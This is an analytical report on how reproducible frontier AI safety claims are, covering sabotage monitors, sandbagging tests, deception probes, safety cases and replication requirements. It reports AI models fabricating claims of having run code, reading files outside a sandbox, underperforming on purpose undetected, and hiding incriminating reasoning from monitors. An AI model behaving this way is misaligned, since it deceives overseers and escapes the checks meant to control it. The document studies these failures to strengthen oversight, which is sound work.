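Anthropic stated which version of the monitor it used in the SHADE-Arena sabotage test and how it chose which scores to report. In the test, a model tries to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic searched for the most effective attack prompts and reported each model's highest score, a cautious choice because higher scores are worse on this test. It had also upgraded the monitor, and it tested every model against the new version. This avoids a problem OpenAI warns about with its own scores, which are generally not comparable between older and newer cards because its graders, policies and datasets change.

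Claims about what a model knows are harder to support. In one coding session, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 reported that its new game strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. The transcript alone shows that the model made this up. The further claim that the model internally represented the result as invented rests on a reading from the natural language autoencoder. That claim would be more convincing if a second, independently trained autoencoder gave the same reading. Anthropic puts little weight on these readings in its overall judgement. It says that they resemble findings from earlier models and don't indicate significant misalignment.

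Anthropic wrote in its summary for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, the company used a sparse autoencoder with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An auditor should ask whether these features reappeared in another training run.

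The claim that sandbagging was absent rests on a grader model's reading of 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological abilities and 300 from cyber tests. The grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If it would have caught every case, the 500 transcripts give 95% confidence that sandbagging occurred in fewer than 0.6% of such transcripts. If it would have caught only half, the limit rises to 1.2%.

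OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose and found that the model could do so undetected. The test covered OpenAI's model and monitors, not Anthropic's grader, but it is a good reason to ask what share of planted cases the grader catches.

In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so the monitor may catch a smaller share of its misbehaviour. If that share fell from, say, 80% to 60%, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour fell by a third, not by half. The actual drop in the share caught may be much smaller, because most of OpenAI's evidence on evading monitors comes from tests in which it told the model to evade them. Human labels for a sample of tasks from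 each model would help to show how much misbehaviour fell.

### What outside reviewers received

Outside reviewers mostly test the model, not the tools the developer used to study it. Anthropic gives external evaluators a version of the model with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. Its description of this testing doesn't mention probes, autoencoders or judges. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists alignment evaluations by AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research, as well as a monitorability evaluation by AISI. The monitorability evaluation probably comes closest to checking an artefact, because it concerns how well a monitor can follow what the model is doing.

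There appears to be no public account of an outside reviewer retraining, or even rerunning, any artefact in the table. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's next card, the outside work is again about models and consists of tests by AISI and a capabilities report by METR, an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have put the model over the next biological risk threshold. Unless that result is set in advance, an outsider who repeated the test would not know what to conclude.

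Testing the model is still valuable. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal evaluations missed the behaviour and that such cases have made it more eager to learn what those evaluations miss.

Reruns would also catch ordinary mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic discovered that it had let the model think in some runs labelled "without thinking".

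As another kind of check, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the draft alignment assessment was fair. The model wrote that the draft was accurate but incomplete, noting for example that two other observations by outside partners appeared only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' approval to describe those observations. Such a review can reveal omissions that an outsider would not see, but the reviewer is the company's own model. It is also a prompted judge, so a second run might have produced different points.

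### Are the most consequential claims the least reproducible?

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument that this level of disclosure is too low. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. The paper argues that in most of machine learning, researchers have to disclose more when a result matters more, but that in frontier AI safety the reverse is often true, which it calls an "evidential inversion". For example, a result on a standard image test usually comes with code, weights and fixed test data, while a finding that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may be reported in prose without the test protocol.

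Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford, in which developers averaged 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero on disclosures about the model itself. No major developer adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite research showing that comparisons of attack success rates often reflect how researchers measured success more than how good the attacks were.

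Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as their main example because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative they could observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre published their own evaluations. Even so, key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues also credit Anthropic with using a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could repeat it.

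The low scores are good evidence of poor transparency, but they don't establish that more consequential claims are less reproducible. Showing that would require comparing the importance and reproducibility of many published claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues instead assign their own ratings to five broad categories, from "high" reproducibility for image tests to "near zero" for conclusions about systemic risk. The ratings seem plausible, but the most consequential claims also tend to involve the most dangerous information, so the pattern may come from the subject matter and not from lax standards. Either way, regulators have to rely on claims that are hard to reproduce.

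### The claim inventory and the three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require a claim inventory with any paper that makes a frontier safety claim. A result such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" becomes such a claim if the authors use it to argue that the model is safe to release. For each claim, the authors would state its scope (the model version and test setting), the materials a reader needs to evaluate it, the uncertainties (including the judge's error rates), and one of three levels of disclosure.

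| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, grading rules, data or substitutes, version numbers, and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Public release is too risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for any redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
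| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for the restriction | Context only, not a conclusion that the model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The proposal gives an invented example of how a review might work. A developer claims that its model falls below a danger threshold for weapons-related help, based on 2,400 prompts that it will show only to the panel. The panel finds that the judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the developer left this out of its threshold calculation. The panel still accepts the claim, with a published caveat. That seems lenient, because an 8% error rate would mean about 190 wrong verdicts of the 2,400, which could matter if the result was close to the threshold.

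The framework would be less useful for claims that can only be checked by retraining. The public tier requires only enough information for someone to rerun the test. A developer could publish one SAE and its test texts and earn the label "Publicly Reproducible", even if the crucial feature never appeared in another training run. The proposed checklist includes reporting uncertainty for every numerical safety claim, but an interval over test items would satisfy it. Adding the number of training runs to the inventory would be a small change.

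### The dispute over disclosure

One argument against wider disclosure is that it could enable misuse. The prompts in a test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and a collection of successful jailbreaks is useful to attackers. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because its questions may end up in the training data of later models. Disclosure could also reveal trade secrets. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review its draft, the company explained that it did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information or draw attention to ways of misusing the model.

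Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a small group can examine secret material without publishing it, as medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already do. They don't list commercial secrecy as a reason to avoid public release, but they allow a single reviewer to check proprietary test systems that contain nothing dangerous. They therefore seem to accept trade secrets as grounds for controlled review, but not for avoiding review. If a developer cannot show its evidence even in confidence, they would let it keep the claim in the paper but not draw a safety conclusion from that claim.

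These objections apply far more to the materials than to the figures missing from the table. The training texts for a deception probe might help someone evade it. But a developer could report, without releasing any artefact, that it trained five probes and that they caught between 89% and 95% of deceptive answers. That would give an attacker almost no help and probably wouldn't tell a competitor much either.

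Few people are qualified to do confidential review, and many of them have worked with the companies they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues would log all access to the materials and exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, which would shrink the pool of reviewers further. Their pilot would cover at most five papers per conference, with 40 to 60 hours of panel time for each. That might be enough to rerun a judge or retrain a linear probe from stored activations, but hardly enough to retrain a large SAE, for which the panel would have to rely on the developer's own replications.

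Companies might also respond by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that developers submit papers to NeurIPS because peer review gives their work more legitimacy than a company report has. That may hold for research papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI published all seven results in the table in system cards, which don't go through conference review. The proposal would affect such results only if the companies or a regulator adopted the same standard.

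## How much replication should a file contain?

The more a safety conclusion depends on a claim, and the less other evidence supports that claim, the more replication the file should contain. No existing standard grades replication this way. The requirement below is a synthesis, and the numbers of training runs it specifies are judgements that no regulator has adopted. It draws on Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which introduced the method, says developers should actively search for reasons their own argument might fail.

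### Grading the demand

Older industries already match effort to risk. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, calls for both high-level and detailed requirements for more critical software, but only high-level ones at a lower level of criticality, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

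A file can need a lot of replication. Barrett and colleagues considered a small fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that must all hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needs about 99.3%, because $0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$.

Other evidence can relax this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the doubts that two independent pieces of evidence leave about the same claim. If the argument can tolerate a doubt of $D$ about the claim, and the other evidence leaves a doubt of $d_o$, the artefact may leave a doubt of at most

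$$d_a = \frac{D}{d_o}$$

Suppose $D$ is 0.7% and the other evidence already gives 90% confidence in the claim. The artefact can then leave at most 7% doubt. This limit falls to 0.7% if there is no other evidence, or if the other evidence completely shares the artefact's blind spots and so adds nothing.

A developer can't convert these percentages into a number of training runs, because a finding can recur in every run and still be wrong. The percentages do support asking for more replication when a claim matters more or has no other evidence behind it. The table suggests how many replications a procedure or content claim should have.

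| If the claim were false | Independent evidence also supports it | The artefact supplies nearly all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The safety conclusion would stand | None | None, but the file labels the finding as exploratory |
| One of several safeguards or arguments would fail | 3 | 10 |
| The safety conclusion would fail | 10 | 29, plus a test on models with a planted behaviour |

Three replications will usually catch gross instability. A finding that appears in half of all runs would reappear in all three replications one time in eight, and in all of ten replications about one time in a thousand. With 29 successes out of 29, the lower bound on the reappearance rate reaches 90%. A developer that can't run the number of replications in its cell should weaken the claim or look for independent evidence, which would move the claim to a less demanding cell.

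A replication has to vary something that could change the result. A linear probe should be retrained on new texts, not just with a new seed. A file claim needs no replications, so its place in the table determines how large and varied the fresh test should be instead. For an absence claim, each replication should repeat the whole search on a model with a planted problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby would accept weaker evidence for less risky items but still insist on a logically sound argument. Similarly, under the top row, a developer need not retrain but still may not present a file claim as a content claim.

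### A record for each artefact

Each artefact that the safety case cites gets one record for each claim it supports. The table shows two example records with invented numbers. One is for the seed-7 probe from the earlier examples, now in use as a live monitor. The other is for an SAE feature, which the safety case cites to argue that the probe will work on new topics, because both supposedly respond to the model's own representation of deception.

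| Field | Live monitor | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The probe flags at least 90% of deceptive answers like those in the test set, and at most 1.5% of honest ones." | "The model represents deception with feature 8112." |
| Kind of claim | File | Content |
| Demand | One of several safeguards; fresh test answers | One of several arguments, with almost no other evidence; 10 replications |
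| Frozen file | Hash of the probe and its threshold; model version | Hash of the dictionary; layer and model version |
| Code and data | Code version; 4,000 training texts and the source of their labels | Code version; training text; the 500 answers used to name the feature |
| What varied | Seed | Seed and training text |
| All runs | 5 started, 5 completed; seed 7 scored best on the 200 selection answers | 10 started; 1 stopped when a machine failed and ran again with the same seed; 10 completed |
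| Pass mark, set beforehand | The 95% interval is above 90% for the catch rate and below 1.5% for false alarms | All 10 dictionaries contain a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 that fires on the same texts |
| Result | 941 of 1,000 caught (92.5% to 95.4%); 46 false alarms in 5,000 (0.7% to 1.2%); pass | 6 of 10 matched (95% lower bound 30%); fail |
| Revalidate after | New model weights; a new threshold; a doubling or halving of the alarm rate; a confirmed case of evasion | New model weights; evidence that the feature responds to something other than deception |

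The hash ties the record to one file, so nobody can replace the probe unnoticed and keep its score. The last field keeps the record from going out of date. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A trigger such as "a doubling of the alarm rate" is useful because staff can check it without reviewing the whole argument again.

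### Weakening a claim that did not replicate

The monitor's record supports its claim as written, but the feature's record does not. Although the original dictionary still contains feature 8112 and the feature still fires on the same answers, these observations do not justify the statement about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that every safety case separate the observation from the conclusion, with one claim about "something measured", another about "something useful", and a justification for moving from the first to the second.

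The developer could now replace its claim with one of the following, depending on what else it finds:

- If the relevant features span the same small subspace in every run: "In all ten replications, the features that fire on deceptive answers lie mostly within the same four-dimensional subspace of the model's activations."
- If they don't: "In one dictionary, feature 8112 fired on 83% of our deceptive answers and 4% of honest ones. Six of ten other dictionaries contained a matching feature."

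The subspace test needs its own pass mark, set in the original plan or before new runs, so the developer can't pick whichever comparison gives ten out of ten.

Neither sentence mentions a representation of deception, so the developer can no longer use the feature to argue in the safety case that the probe will work on new topics. The developer has to test the probe on those topics or limit the safety case's claim to the ones already tested. The probe's own record still passes, because the claim in that record never depended on the feature.

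In an outside review of a real safety case, Barrett and colleagues separated narrow and strong claims in much the same way. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The reviewers found that the company's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

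### Runs that agree and are all wrong

Even if all ten dictionaries had contained the feature, every run would have used the same model, and the developer would have named the feature from the same 500 answers. If the deceptive answers in that set all sound nervous, a feature for nervousness could recur just as reliably as a feature for deception.

The matches help to decide between these explanations only to the extent that one explanation makes them more likely. Assume that each new dictionary contains a match with probability 98% if the feature represents deception and 95% if it represents nervousness. Ten matches then multiply the odds in favour of deception by

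$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.95}\right)^{10} \approx 1.36$$

A reader who began with even odds would be only 58% confident that the feature represents deception. The developer could instead test the feature on lies told in a calm tone. If the feature would fire with 90% probability under the deception explanation and 10% under the nervousness one, a single positive result would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that after one successful test, another success of the same kind is no surprise, so developers should look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

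New data can provide such evidence if the labels are new too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* trains probes for unsafe replies on six language models, but all the labels come from a single classifier, Llama Guard 3, so the probes may share its blind spots. For a deception probe, a developer should therefore have other people write and label some of the new texts, preferably without seeing the old ones.

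A different method can help for the same reason. For example, a developer could check the SAE feature against a probe it trained on raw activations from other texts, or against a behavioural test that uses no activations. Bloomfield and Rushby give a software example in which testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and inspecting the code with an automated tool gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if their blind spots are independent. If the tool only settles doubts that testing has already settled, the total stays at 95%.

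Two artefacts can be less independent than they look. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Training for the chat versions' autoencoders started from the base versions' autoencoders, so a match between the two is not an independent replication.

Planted behaviours let the developer compare the artefact's findings with a known answer. The developer trains some copies of the model to behave in a known way, such as lying about one topic, and trains other copies on harmless texts. A team that doesn't know which copies are which then applies the artefact to all of them. The harmless copies are a check for false alarms, since an artefact that flagged every copy as deceptive would detect every planted behaviour. If the team finds nine of ten planted behaviours, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 61%.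 Natural deception may be harder to find, so the developer should plant several kinds of behaviour and report the results for each.

### What replication costs

Cost is a weak objection to replicating probes, but frontier models are too expensive to replicate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that training probes on saved activations took up to two hours on one GPU, and that storing the activations and datasets cost less than $10 a month. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations for probes that read a single layer. They trained their probes on small machines rather than the much larger systems needed to run Gemini.

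Small autoencoders also take little compute to train. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes training 30 of them for Gemma 2 9B in 60 hours on two GPUs, or about 4 GPU-hours each. The compute needed for reward models varies much more. A full-size run in *ResponseRank* (2025) took about 1.5 hours on one GPU. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports 64 GPU-hours for each pass through the data for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 1,280 for one with 70 billion. The most expensive language models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

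The dollar figures in the first four rows below assume $3 per GPU-hour and, for the reward models, one pass through the data. They are rough because the studies used different GPUs.

| Artefact | One training run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, with saved activations | Up to 2 GPU-hours | Up to $60 |
| Small autoencoder for a model with 9 billion parameters | 4 GPU-hours | $120 |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 64 GPU-hours | About $1,900 |
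| Reward model with 70 billion parameters | 1,280 GPU-hours | About $38,000 |
| Frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Billions of dollars |

The autoencoders behind that figure each trained on about 500 million tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an earlier public collection, has more than 400 autoencoders, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the collection used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, an average of just under 0.04% per autoencoder. If the same ratio held for a model that cost $300 million to train, replicating one autoencoder ten times would cost about $1.1 million. This estimate is very rough because the collection covers models of several sizes.

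A developer should replicate the autoencoder that its safety case cites, not every autoencoder it has trained. Gemma Scope 2 is a useful precedent. McDougall and colleagues include extra seeds for selected layers, but only for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Replicating everything would have been a much larger job, since the project already involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

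Producing new data often takes more resources than repeating a training run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a reward model that took about 120 GPU-hours to train and whose training data took about 2,457 GPU-hours to generate. Repeating that training with a new seed would use about a twentieth of the GPU-hours needed to generate a new dataset, but it would not reveal errors in the data. Once runs with a few different seeds give similar results, a developer should probably spend the rest of its budget on new texts and labels.

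Review also takes a lot of people's time. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on a single round, mostly without the developer's involvement. Short records in a fixed format would at least save reviewers from reconstructing what the developer did.

Full replication is too expensive for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Repeating those runs ten times would have doubled the total. A developer that wants to claim its training method produces honest models therefore has to replicate the method on smaller models and argue that the result carries over to the frontier model, or drop the claim.

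### Gaming the requirement

The obvious way to game the requirement is to train extra probes and report only the successes. If each replication passes with probability 70%, a developer that trains only ten would see all ten pass about 3% of the time, but one that secretly trains 20 would have at least ten successes to report 98% of the time.

Registering the seeds in advance does not fully prevent this, because the developer could try them privately first. A better rule is for the auditor to choose the seeds after the developer hands over the hashes of its code and data. The developer can still practise with other seeds, but this only helps if it produces a method that also works with seeds the developer has not seen, which is the purpose of the requirement. Where runs take little compute, the auditor can also retrain one or two artefacts itself.

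Stopping developers from gaming the wording may be harder. A developer could record its SAE finding as a file claim, which needs no replication, and then call feature 8112 "the deception feature" throughout the safety case. Readers would take that name for a content claim. The reviewer should therefore compare the wording of the argument with that of the record, and ask for replications wherever the argument depends on a stronger claim than the one recorded.

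### The risk of false precision

Critics of numerical confidence worry that it makes weak evidence look exact. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, gives this worry some support. Before the accident, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates can mislead too, as when people interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

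Formulas for calculating confidence in a safety argument also deserve caution. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods and got implausible results from all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the simple multiplication behind the 99.3% figure for general use, because it produces low values almost regardless of how the argument works. They still consider it right when each step depends on the ones before it.

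Their newer method can also give odd results. In the software example, two independent methods gave 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the developer is only 90% sure that the methods are independent and adequate, and multiply the two figures to get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding a second method has apparently made the claim less certain. This happens because the formula assigns zero confidence to the claim if the assumption fails, even though the test results would still be some evidence for it.

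A developer should not use the bounds in its records to calculate a single probability that the system is safe. "Six of ten dictionaries, lower bound 30%" describes how often a feature reappears when the seed and training text change. It does not include the chance that the labels are wrong, which the record should describe separately in words. The thresholds of 3, 10 and 29 replications are conventions, so a result just below one should prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

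Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to count minor unresolved concerns as well as judge each one, since ten may be acceptable where a hundred would not. A reviewer might accept one feature that reappeared in nine of ten runs, but should be much less comfortable with a safety case that relies on twenty such features.
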